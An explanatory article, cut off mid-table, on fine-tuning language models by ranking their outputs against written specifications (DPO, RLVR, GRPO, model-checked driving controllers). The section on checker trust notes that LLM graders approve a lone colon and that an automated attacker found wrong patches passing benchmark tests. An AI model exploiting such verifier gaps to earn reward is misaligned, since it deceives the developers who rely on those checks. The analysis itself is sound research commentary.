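# Ranking language model outputs by specification compliance instead of human preference

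## What does it mean to rank outputs by compliance with a specification?

Ranking by specification compliance is a way to fine-tune a language model without asking people which of its answers they prefer. A program checks several answers to the same prompt against a list of written requirements and counts how many each answer meets. Answers that meet more requirements rank higher, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like them. The requirements can be traffic rules for a driving controller, tests for code, or a word limit.

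### Fine-tuning on human comparisons

A language model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns from a very large body of writing to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Fine-tuning is any further training that adapts the model to a purpose. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, point out that imitation alone is limited because it works token by token, while people judge an answer as a whole, for qualities such as truth and safety that next-token training optimises only indirectly.

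In a human comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that is better as a whole. The prompt and the two answers, with one marked as preferred, form a preference pair. Such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, according to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023).

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the pairs to use in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, so that the preferred answer in each pair gets the higher number. The usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference:

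$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

In the second stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model so that its answers score well on the reward model. A KL divergence penalty with weight $\beta$ limits how far the model's probabilities move from the original ones. Without this penalty, the model can drift towards answers unlike any that the reward model learned from, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

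Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised problem has an exact solution: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging that solution expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

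$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone, so subtracting one answer's reward from another's removes it. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x, y_w) - h_\theta(x, y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

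- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model.
- $h_\theta(x, y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of answer $y$ above the reference model's value. It is negative if training has lowered it.
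- $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty from RLHF. A larger value holds the model closer to the reference.

Training lowers the loss by making $y_w$ more probable relative to $y_l$, with both measured against the reference model. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly count for more in each update. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

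### A program in place of the rater

The DPO loss does not depend on who chose the preferred output $y_w$, so a program can choose it by checking outputs against a written specification. The Bradley–Terry model behind DPO fits this case imperfectly, because it treats preferences as probabilistic, as they are when raters disagree, while a deterministic program returns the same verdict every time. Under the model, certainty corresponds to an infinite reward gap, so the loss on these pairs keeps falling as the gap widens.

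A specification is a written requirement on an output, precise enough for a program, called the verifier, to decide whether the output meets it. "Write in more than 400 words" is a specification, but "write with a funny tone" is too imprecise to be one. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives both examples and lists 25 types of instruction that a simple program can check. An output's compliance score is the number, share or weighted sum of the specifications it satisfies. The compliance rank orders several outputs for one prompt from the highest score to the lowest.

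Suppose a prompt asks a model to explain why the sea is salty in under 100 words, using the words "river" and "mineral" and no commas. The model writes three answers.

| Answer | Under 100 words | Both keywords | No commas | Compliance score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes (62 words) | yes | yes | 3 | 1 |
| B | yes (85 words) | yes | no (three commas) | 2 | 2 |
| C | no (130 words) | no ("mineral" missing) | yes | 1 | 3 |

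The ranking yields three preference pairs: A over B, A over C, and B over C. In general, $m$ answers with different scores yield $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. A script of a few lines can do all the checking. But the ranking would be the same if answer A gave a false explanation for the salt, because none of the specifications concerns truth. A person who read all three answers might well have put C first.

Even specifications this simple are sometimes hard to check, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that very few instructions are fully verifiable. In their example, a model is told to end an email with the line "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the line in bold, a plain text match rejects an email that most people would accept. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser check, which also tests the answer with its formatting marks, first line or last line removed. This check can wrongly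 accept answers, since one that breaks a word limit may pass without its first line.

A verifier can also return a single pass or fail for the whole prompt instead of a count, which changes a model's score. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in November 2023 using the strict check, it followed 83.57% of individual instructions, but followed every instruction in only 76.89% of prompts.

### How far to trust each kind of checker

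Model checkers and proof checkers give the most conclusive results. A model checker such as NuSMV works on a world model, which is a finite description of the states an environment can be in and the possible changes between them. It checks every sequence of events that the description allows and returns a counterexample if any breaks the specification. A proof checker such as Lean confirms each step of a mathematical proof.

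With these tools, most errors enter earlier, when somebody translates the requirement into logic or the environment into a world model. Language models do this translation badly. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations from ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, kept the intended meaning (cited in Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Safe LLM Agents*). Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe a similar limit of Lean in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty checking. Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but the statement may still misrepresent the problem its writer had in mind.

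A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs, and a simulator runs a controller through chosen scenes. A pass means only that nothing went wrong on those runs, so an output can pass and still violate the specification. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a Python coding benchmark, 80-fold, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Both figures come from Gupta and Joshi's review.

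Short scripts reliably check what they literally test for, but they easily fail on anything else. For example, a script that compares a final answer with an answer key has to recognise that "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number. In mathematics, such scripts almost never accept a wrong answer (precision is at least 0.99), but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, where a correct answer can take many more forms, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers.

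LLM graders are language models that judge whether an output meets a requirement. They can check requirements that no script can express, such as tone, but they also make mistakes on objective requirements. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one LLM grader produced 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted) and 16.2% false negatives (right answers rejected). A rule-based script on the same set produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives. Some LLM graders also approve a response that consists of a single colon.

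This order of trust is rough. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on the family it belongs to. For instance, test suites usually err by accepting too much, but when language models wrote tests for software repairs, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Evidence about compliance ranking comes from all four kinds of checker, and a result from a model checker is weak evidence about an LLM grader. The later sections therefore name the kind of checker behind each result.

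### From human preferences to verifiable rewards

Training on human preferences predates the chatbots that made it famous. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) dates the method's origins to the years up to 2018 and the first work on language models to 2019–2022. Paul Christiano and five colleagues published an early landmark, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, in 2017. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023), their method trained the reward function and the model at the same time, with a person picking the preferred output throughout training. By 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT had set the standard recipe of supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model, then PPO.

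Direct preference optimisation (DPO) appeared in May 2023 and made training on preferences much simpler, though the preference pairs still came from people. Yang and colleagues' method, DPO via automated feedback (DPO-AF), takes the pairs from a model checker or a driving simulator instead.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in November 2024. Lambert and colleagues kept the RLHF objective, including its penalty, but replaced the reward model with a verifier that gave a reward of 10 to answers that passed and 0 to those that failed. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems with answer keys, and the other half were instructions with checkable constraints of the kind that Zhou and colleagues had catalogued. Earlier researchers had used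 similar rewards for mathematics alone, or had rewarded code for running correctly. Lambert and colleagues made the method one stage of a general training recipe, after DPO on ordinary preference pairs.

RLVR as such contains no ranking, since each answer earns its reward alone. Comparison comes back in with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that developers now commonly pair with it. The model produces a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, the verifier gives each a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes an advantage:

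$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. For the three answers about the sea, if only full compliance earns a reward, the rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about 1.41 for A and −0.71 for both B and C. If the reward is the share of specifications met, the advantages are about 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so training pushes B's probability neither up nor down. When every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

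The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 popularised pairing verifier rewards with GRPO, and according to Gupta and Joshi, RLVR is now the basis of most open reasoning models. Developers of closed models have taken a similar approach. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a Transformer article by International AI Safety Report authors, reports that developers now train all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning.

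The word "verifiable" has stretched along the way. A recent laboratory report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), gives unusual detail on this. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used a variant of GRPO to train five specialist versions of its largest model, with 8 to 128 attempts per prompt, and then merged them. In at least four of the five, an LLM grader supplied some or all of the reward:

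- For search, a grader compared the submitted answer with the known one.
- For knowledge work, a grader scored the finished files against the task's criteria.
- For tool use, programmatic checks on the final state of a database counted alongside a grader's verdicts.
- For reasoning, rules scored code, logic puzzles and multiple-choice questions, and a grader served as the fallback in mathematics and science.

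Srivastava and Aggarwal find that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) still dominates alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match what people want, and that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mainly contributes to step-by-step reasoning. Lambert notes that reasoning models trained heavily with RLVR still use large amounts of RLHF.

Whether compliance rankings could replace more human preference judgments depends on the quality of the signal, cost, and overfitting. A model trained on counts of satisfied specifications may or may not turn out better than one trained on human choices, since an irrelevant answer, such as one about whales, can rank first. Running a script costs almost nothing, but someone has to write the specifications and, for a model checker, build the world model. The model may also learn the particular specifications used to rank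 its training answers without improving on held-out specifications, which played no part in the ranking.

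## How does a model checker rank a language model's answers?

A model checker cannot process English, so DPO-AF converts each answer into a controller, a small machine with a fixed rule for every move, and checks the controller against a list of traffic rules. The answer's compliance score is the number of traffic rules the controller satisfies. Yang and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B, an open language model with about seven billion parameters, using 15 traffic rules. People supplied the vocabulary, the world model and the rules, and all later steps were automated.

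### Vocabulary, world model and rules

The vocabulary consists of propositions and actions. A proposition is a statement about the surroundings that is true or false at a given moment. The driving experiment used ten propositions. Three were about lights (the traffic light is green, the left-turn light is green, the left-turn light is flashing), three were about other cars (opposite, from the left, from the right), three were about pedestrians (on the left, on the right, ahead) and one was about a stop sign. The car had four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight.

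Each state of the world model is one combination of true and false propositions, so $n$ propositions give $2^n$ candidate states. The designer adds a transition from one state to another wherever the real environment could make that change, then deletes every state with no incoming or outgoing transitions. For a traffic light with the propositions red, yellow and green, three of the eight candidate states remain, and their transitions form a cycle. Yang and colleagues built a separate model for each kind of junction, such as a two-way stop sign or a roundabout, and merged them into one.

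Mistakes are easy to make here. Yang and colleagues give the traffic light's order as red, green, yellow, red, but list its transitions as green to red, red to yellow and yellow to green, which reverses the cycle. The error is harmless in an illustration, but a model checker has nothing to compare the transitions with, so it would prove properties of the reversed cycle.

A cautious designer can keep every state and allow every transition so that no real event is missing. This makes the check much slower, and a controller can fail it because of events that never happen on a road.

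The rules are formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Each formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of moments. The appendix by Yang and colleagues gives the grammar:

$$\varphi ::= p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi \lor \varphi \mid \bigcirc\varphi \mid \varphi \,\mathsf{U}\, \varphi$$

Here $p$ is a proposition or an action, $\neg$ means "not" and $\lor$ means "or". The formula $\bigcirc\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at the next moment. The formula $\varphi \,\mathsf{U}\, \psi$ means that $\psi$ holds at some moment and $\varphi$ holds at every moment before it. "Eventually $\varphi$", written $\Diamond\varphi$, is short for $\text{true} \,\mathsf{U}\, \varphi$, and "always $\varphi$", written $\Box\varphi$, is short for $\neg\Diamond\neg\varphi$.

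In a talk on the method, Yang and colleagues give the example of two traffic lights at one crossing. With $g_1$ and $g_2$ for "light 1 is green" and "light 2 is green", the requirement is:

$$\Box\Diamond g_1 \;\land\; \Box\Diamond g_2 \;\land\; \Box(\neg g_1 \lor \neg g_2)$$

From any moment on, each light will turn green at some later point, and the two are never green together.

Five of the 15 driving rules matter for what follows:

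- $\Phi_1 = \Box(\text{pedestrian} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{stop})$
- $\Phi_3 = \Box(\neg\text{green traffic light} \rightarrow \neg\text{go straight})$
- $\Phi_5 = \Box(\text{car from left} \lor \text{pedestrian at right} \rightarrow \neg\text{turn right})$
- $\Phi_9 = \Box(\text{car from left} \rightarrow \neg(\text{turn left} \lor \text{turn right}))$
- $\Phi_{11} = \Box((\text{turn right} \land \neg\text{green traffic light}) \rightarrow \neg\text{car from left})$

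The "eventually" operator sets no deadline, so a car that drives past a pedestrian and stops a mile later satisfies $\Phi_1$. Six of the 15 formulas contain this operator, and the other nine only specify conditions that must hold at each moment.

### From a list of steps to a controller

The language model receives a task, such as "turn right at the traffic light", and a prompt to answer in numbered steps. Sampling the model several times gives different lists of steps.

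Given a second prompt, the same language model then restates each list in the fixed vocabulary. Without this step, the model checker would treat "oncoming traffic" and "car from left" as unrelated, and the controller would fail because of its wording alone.

An algorithm called GLM2FSA converts the restated list into a finite-state automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models*, introduced it. A grammar parser splits each step into verb phrases and a few keywords, such as "if" and "wait". Each step becomes one state, and the first step becomes the starting state. The keywords decide which transitions leave it:

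| Wording of the step | Resulting transitions |
|---|---|
| "do A" | Do A and go to the next state, whatever the surroundings |
| "if C, do A" | If C holds, do A and move on; if not, do nothing and stay |
| "if C, do A; if not C, do B" | Two transitions, which can lead to different states |
| "wait for C, then do A" | Do nothing and stay until C holds, then do A and move on |
| "do A until C" | Keep doing A and stay until C holds, then move on |
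| "go back to step 1" | Jump to the state for step 1 |

No language model takes part in this conversion, so the same restated text always gives the same controller.

In the later published version of the GLM2FSA paper, Yang, Neary and Topcu (2025) explain why, in their setting, software cannot replace the language model by constructing a compliant controller directly from the world model and formulas. The formulas may state only the critical safety requirements, and they leave out most of what a driver has to know to complete the task. The formulas in the driving experiment likewise restrict when a car may turn right but do not describe how to make the turn, so that knowledge has to come from the language model.

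### A right turn, from text to counterexample

Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 answered the right-turn task with five steps. In the first four, the driver watches the light, starts moving forward if it turns green, looks left for oncoming traffic, and checks for pedestrians on the right if no traffic is coming. The fifth step is "If it is safe, turn your vehicle right." Once restated and converted, the steps become a controller with six states.

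| State | Condition for moving on | Action |
|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | none | observe the light |
| $q_1$ | the light is green | go straight |
| $q_2$ | none | look for a car from the left |
| $q_3$ | no car from the left | check for a pedestrian on the right |
| $q_4$ | no pedestrian on the right | turn right |
| $q_5$ | end of the list | |

Wherever a condition fails, the controller does nothing and stays in its state.

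The model checker needs the controller and the world model as a single system, called the product automaton. Each of its states is a pair $(p, q)$ of a world state and a controller state. The world model for a junction with a traffic light has five states, so the product has at most $5 \times 6 = 30$ pairs. It starts in $q_0$ with any world state. The possible successors of a pair are:

$$\delta_{\mathfrak{P}}\big((p,q)\big) = \{(p',q') : \delta_{\mathcal{M}}(p,p') = 1 \text{ and } \delta(q, \lambda(p), a, q') = 1 \text{ for some action } a\}$$

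- $\delta_{\mathcal{M}}(p,p') = 1$ means that the world model $\mathcal{M}$ allows the change from $p$ to $p'$.
- $\lambda(p)$ is the set of propositions that are true in world state $p$.
- $\delta(q, \lambda(p), a, q') = 1$ means that the controller, in state $q$ and with those propositions true, can take action $a$ and go to $q'$.

Each move has a label that combines the true propositions $\lambda(p)$ with the action $a$, and the formulas apply to the sequence of labels. In this definition, the car's actions don't affect how its surroundings can change, whereas in the 2022 version of GLM2FSA the allowed changes depended on the action. The definition also assumes that every action succeeds.

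NuSMV now decides, for each formula, whether it holds on every sequence that the product can generate. There are infinitely many sequences, but only 30 pairs, so the software can search for a path or a loop that breaks the formula. For $\Phi_5$ it found one and returned it as a counterexample:

$$(p_0, q_3),\; (p_4, q_4),\; (p_1, q_5)$$

In $q_3$ no car is coming from the left, so the controller goes on to check for pedestrians. Meanwhile, the light turns red and a car arrives from the left. The only condition for leaving $q_4$ is that no pedestrian is on the right, so the controller turns into the path of the car without checking the left again.

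After fine-tuning, the model's answer had three steps, and the controller checks for the car and the pedestrian together:

| State | Condition for moving on | Action |
|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | none | observe the light |
| $q_1$ | none | look for a car from the left and a pedestrian on the right |
| $q_2$ | no car from the left and no pedestrian on the right | turn right |
| $q_3$ | end of the list | |

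The action "turn right" can now occur only in a label that contains neither "car from left" nor "pedestrian at right", so no sequence can break $\Phi_5$. Yang and colleagues report that this controller satisfies all 15 formulas. It no longer waits for a green light before turning right, but none of the formulas requires it to.

Yang and colleagues argue that a person reading the first list would probably not have caught the fault. That is plausible for the controller, but the original text is less clearly at fault. The instruction there was to turn "if it is safe", which a sensible driver would take to include a second look to the left. Restating it in the fixed vocabulary narrowed the condition to "no pedestrian at right". The model checker therefore found a real error in the controller, but the translation had at least contributed to it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that restating can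 introduce violations, and they treat this as a problem for training to reduce, because a list that translates badly gets a lower score.

The appendix also prints NuSMV code for the two right-turn controllers, but the code does not match them. In the code for the first, the car may turn right whenever the light is green and no car is coming from the right, with no check to the left. In the code for the second, the car turns one moment after finding the way clear, and nothing in the code prevents another car from arriving in between. Taken literally, that controller would break $\Phi_5$ too. The listings may be simplified illustrations, but they show that a controller can pass if the encoding has it act at the same moment as it observes, and fail if it acts one moment later.

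### From verdicts to training pairs

Suppose the model had produced both right-turn lists for the same prompt. The second list scores 15. The first scores at most 12, because it fails $\Phi_5$, the only failure Yang and colleagues mention, and turning right on red in front of a car from the left also breaks $\Phi_9$ and $\Phi_{11}$. The second list therefore becomes the preferred answer $y_w$ and the first becomes $y_l$.

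Ranking $m$ answers to each of $N$ tasks yields $N \times m(m-1)/2$ preference pairs, or fewer if some answers tie. Yang and colleagues collected about 3,000 pairs.

DPO trains on only the prompt and the two English answers, using the loss function from the previous section. It does not use the controllers, formulas or counterexamples. In the GLM2FSA papers, by contrast, a person reads the counterexample and rewrites the prompt to address it. In the 2025 version, this manual procedure raised the probability that a generated controller satisfied the specifications by 40 percent.

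To save memory, Yang and colleagues did not update all of Llama-2's parameters. They used low-rank updates, which leave a weight matrix $W$ of size $d \times d$ as it is and add a product of two thin matrices:

$$\tilde{W} = W + AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times k},\; B \in \mathbb{R}^{k \times d},\; k \ll d$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together hold $2dk$ numbers instead of $d^2$. For example, with $d = 4{,}096$ and $k = 8$, that is 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

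### Ranking with a simulator

For many systems nobody has a world model, and building one may be too hard. DPO-AF then runs the controller in the real system or a simulator and records which propositions were true and which actions the controller took. A program checks each recorded run against each formula, and the score for a formula $\Phi$ is a share:

$$\mathbb{P}_\Phi = \frac{\text{number of runs that satisfy } \Phi}{\text{total number of runs}}$$

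The answer with the higher share is preferred. This is simple for one formula, but with 15, one answer can have a higher share on some formulas and a lower share on others, and the ranking rule does not specify how to combine the shares.

A theorem connects the two kinds of check. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the world model, $\mathcal{C}$ the controller and $\mathcal{S}$ the real system, and let $G(\mathcal{C},\mathcal{S})$ stand for the runs that the controller produces in that system. If $\mathcal{M}$ captures every transition that $\mathcal{S}$ allows, then:

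$$\mathcal{M} \otimes \mathcal{C} \models \Phi \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; G(\mathcal{C}, \mathcal{S}) \models \Phi$$

The symbol $\otimes$ forms the product automaton, and $\models$ means "satisfies". The proof is that if some real run broke $\Phi$, a complete world model would contain that run, and the model checker would have found it as a counterexample.

The proof applies only to the world model. If the designer forgot that a light can fail or that a cyclist can appear, the proof does not guarantee anything about the real world. Yang and colleagues suggest using recorded runs to look for such gaps. If a run breaks a formula that the model checker has proved, the world model is missing something, but finding no such run does not prove that the world model is complete.

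Recorded runs are also finite, while LTL formulas describe infinite sequences. This does not matter for $\Phi_5$, because a forbidden turn is visible when it happens. But if the recording stops after a pedestrian appears and before the car has stopped, the run looks like a violation of $\Phi_1$, even though the car may have stopped a second later. Strictly, the theorem's one-sentence proof therefore works only for formulas whose violations show up within a finite stretch.

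### The driving experiment

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the 3,000 pairs for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and repeated the training five times with the pairs in a different order. The loss levelled off after about 100 epochs. By the end, the model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the other one in nearly 100% of pairs.

That figure shows only that the model had learned the ranking. To test what the model writes when asked for a new list, Yang and colleagues also saved a copy of it every 20 epochs, had each copy write controllers for various driving tasks, and checked these with NuSMV. The share of specifications satisfied rose from about 60% before training to above 90% at the end, or from about nine to more than 13.5 of 15 specifications. At that average, a typical controller could still break one traffic rule.

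The share rose on training tasks and on validation tasks, which had no pairs in the training data, so the model did more than memorise lists for particular manoeuvres. But both sets of tasks used the same vocabulary and the same 15 formulas, so the experiment had no held-out specifications. Yang and colleagues expect some overfitting to the driving domain and defend it.

Part of the gain may also come from wording. A list can score higher because it describes safer driving or because it is easier to restate cleanly in the fixed vocabulary. The method is meant to improve both, and the reported scores do not separate them. The distinction hardly matters for a system that will run the converted controller, but it is important when judging whether the language model has learned to drive more safely.

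The simulator provides a partly independent test. Yang and colleagues ran controllers from before and after fine-tuning several times each in Carla, an open driving simulator, and measured the share of runs that satisfied each of the first five formulas. All five shares were higher after fine-tuning. They conclude from this that a simulator can replace the model checker where no world model exists. The evidence for that is thin, because it shows only that the same model improved on both checks. The training pairs came from converted controllers, ranked by how many formulas each satisfied. A stricter test would rank the same answers by both methods and count how often they agree, or train a second model on the simulator's rankings alone.

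Yang and colleagues also argue that the controllers carry over to real roads. A controller's decisions depend only on what is detected, so it should behave the same in simulation and on real roads if an object detector works equally well on images from both. They compared the detector Grounded SAM on images from Carla and on real driving photographs, and found similar accuracy at each level of confidence. But a detector that missed many pedestrians would still pass this comparison if it missed them equally often in both settings. The simulator runs also took their propositions from Carla's own record of every object's position. A real car has no such record, so a controller that satisfies $\Phi_5$ perfectly will still turn in front of a car that its detector has missed.

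The paper presents automatic ranking as a cheaper substitute for human feedback, but the experiment did not compare the two. Yang and colleagues did not have raters rank the same answers or train a second copy of Llama-2 on human choices. The 60% and 90% figures compare the same model before and after fine-tuning. They also did not record what human labelling would have cost, or how long it took to write the formulas and draw the world models. They argue that automatic ranking is cheaper because human labelling takes labour for every pair, while the model checker takes labour only once.

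### A later version without ranking

In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), from the same group at the University of Texas at Austin, changed several parts of the method. The language model now writes a short robot program instead of a list in English. The program can call functions that report on the surroundings, such as whether the robot sees a pedestrian, and functions that make the robot act, such as by stopping or setting a speed. An algorithm called Exe2FSA parses the program into a syntax tree and converts the tree into an automaton, using a fixed rule for each programming keyword.

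This removes the weakest step of DPO-AF, because a program already uses a fixed vocabulary and no language model has to restate it. The automaton also describes the code that the robot will run. The world model needs no expert, because it contains every combination of the propositions and a transition between every two of them, which is the cautious option from earlier. The theorem's condition then holds automatically for the propositions in the list. However, the number of states doubles with each added proposition, which is manageable here because the robots have only a few.

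One example closely resembles the right turn. The task was to turn right at a 90-degree junction, and the rule was:

$$\Box(\text{pedestrian} \rightarrow \bigcirc \neg\text{publish velocity})$$

"Publish velocity" means sending the motors a speed, so the rule forbids driving in the moment after the robot sees a pedestrian. Unlike $\Phi_5$, the rule explicitly places the action one moment after the observation. The first program stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without checking again. In the counterexample, a second pedestrian appears just after the stop. Another program sampled from the same language model passed.

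Long tasks need many such programs in a row, and checking the whole sequence would be slow. Yang, Ward and colleagues therefore offer a theorem that two programs run in sequence satisfy a safety property if each satisfies it alone and the step from the end of the first to the start of the second cannot cause a violation. A safety property is a requirement whose every violation can be detected after a finite number of steps. "Never turn right while a car is coming from the left" is a safety property, but "eventually stop" is not.

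The theorem as stated in 2024 is too strong. For example, suppose the safety property is "turn at most once" and two programs each turn once, partway through. Each program satisfies the property and the step between them involves no turn, but running them in sequence produces two turns. The theorem holds for rules that only relate one moment to the next, like the pedestrian rule above. The other rules in the experiments relate moments no further apart than that, so the flaw does not affect the reported results. It would affect anyone who applied the theorem to rules that span more than two consecutive moments.

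Yang, Ward and colleagues also replaced the ranking and DPO with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They kept only the programs that satisfied every specification and trained the language model to imitate them. They used three specifications for an outdoor robot and 100 examples, each pairing a driving task with a program that had passed.

On separate driving tasks, training raised the probability of a compliant program by more than 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent. Training took under five minutes on a single Nvidia A100, a common AI processor. Putting one worked example in the prompt, without training, did equally well. On an indoor robot and a robot dog, the probability rose by 30 percent on average, over 20 programs per task. The dog's rules were new to the model but similar in form to the old ones. One forbids the dog from moving in the moment after it sees a person.

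Yang, Bhatt and colleagues revised the paper in November 2025. In the new abstract, they report a 30 percent increase in the probability of a compliant program. They also report that training takes half as long as fine-tuning on full programs, because the language model now has to learn only the short components, which the theorem allows the robot to combine.

Yang, Ward and colleagues say that imitation needs fewer examples than ranking and converges faster. Imitation used 100 examples and ranking used 3,000 pairs, which fits their claim, but the tasks, the rules and the form of the answers also differed, and the 2024 paper does not test both methods on the same problem. The difference in rules may matter most. With three specifications, a fair share of samples will satisfy all of them, so a simple filter leaves enough to learn from. With 15 specifications, of which answers satisfy nine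 on average, perfect answers may be rare at the start. Training on rankings can still use the difference between an answer that satisfies 11 specifications and one that satisfies eight, while a filter would discard both.

A third paper from the group returned to ranking, this time as the method to beat. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LAD-VF*, leave the language model's parameters alone and improve its prompt instead. A model checker reports the share of specifications violated, and a second language model uses this to suggest better wording for the prompt. For comparison they trained a model by the DPO-AF procedure, again with 15 specifications:

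| Method | Share of specifications satisfied (test tasks) |
|---|---|
| DPO-AF procedure | 0.978 |
| Improved prompt plus worked examples | 0.950 |
| Improved prompt | 0.860 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0.800 |
| Specifications listed in the prompt | 0.013 |

The top score supports the original result, although both come from the same group. The bottom score is strange because listing the specifications in the prompt scored 0.45 on the navigation robot in another test in the same paper. The gap is unexplained, so small differences between these methods are not very reliable.

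The comparison also covered robots that the training had not included. On 20 tasks per robot, the model trained by the DPO-AF procedure scored 0.90 on the navigation robot, 0.63 on an indoor delivery robot and 0.75 on a robot arm. The improved prompt's scores fell less, at 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85. These results are compatible with the gains on other robots in the 2024 paper. Even after the drop, the trained model did better than a prompt that only listed the specifications, which scored 0.43 on the delivery robot and 0.60 on the arm. Neither later paper includes a model trained on human feedback.

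## What is lost when compliance is reduced to a rank?

For each controller in the driving experiment, NuSMV returned 15 pass-or-fail verdicts, with a counterexample for every failed formula. Counting the passes discarded the counterexamples and most of the information in the verdicts. Fifteen verdicts can form $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ patterns, but a count has only 16 possible values, and 455 of the patterns share the score 12. DPO then used only one bit from each pair of counts, namely which answer scored higher.

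### Pairs and ties

$N$ tasks with $m$ answers each give at most $N \times m(m-1)/2$ preference pairs. Each group of $t$ answers with equal scores removes $t(t-1)/2$ pairs, because a tied pair has no winner. Four answers that score 14, 13, 13 and 3 therefore give five pairs instead of six. A large number of pairs can also look like more evidence than it is, since the 45 pairs that ten answers can give all follow from ten scores.

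Ties are a much bigger problem if the verifier returns a single pass or fail. If $k$ of $m$ answers pass, there are $k(m-k)$ pairs of a passing and a failing answer. Eight answers give at most 16 such pairs, only seven if one answer passes, and none if all pass or all fail. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports training a model on mathematics problems with an answer-checking script and having to skip roughly half of the problems in each batch because they gave no pairs. Switching to GRPO does not help, since equal rewards give advantages of zero.

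A tie does not mean that two answers are equally good. Two controllers can both score 12 and fail entirely different rules.

### The size of the gap

Suppose answer A passes 14 specifications, B passes 13 and C passes 3. Suppose also that training has so far raised A's log-probability by 2 more than B's and by 2 more than C's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss for the pair A over B is

$$-\log \sigma(0.1 \times 2) \approx 0.60$$

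The loss for A over C is also 0.60, because the formula does not include the scores. The two pairs therefore have equal weight in training, even though B breaks one more rule than A and C breaks 11 more.

Training on all three pairs does not bring the spacing back. At the start of training every pair pulls equally hard, so B's win over C and its loss to A cancel out. This happens wherever B lies between the other two. GRPO, given the counts as rewards, treats the cases differently:

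| Scores of A, B and C | Net DPO push on B at the start | GRPO advantages of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 13, 3 | none | 0.81, 0.60, −1.41 |
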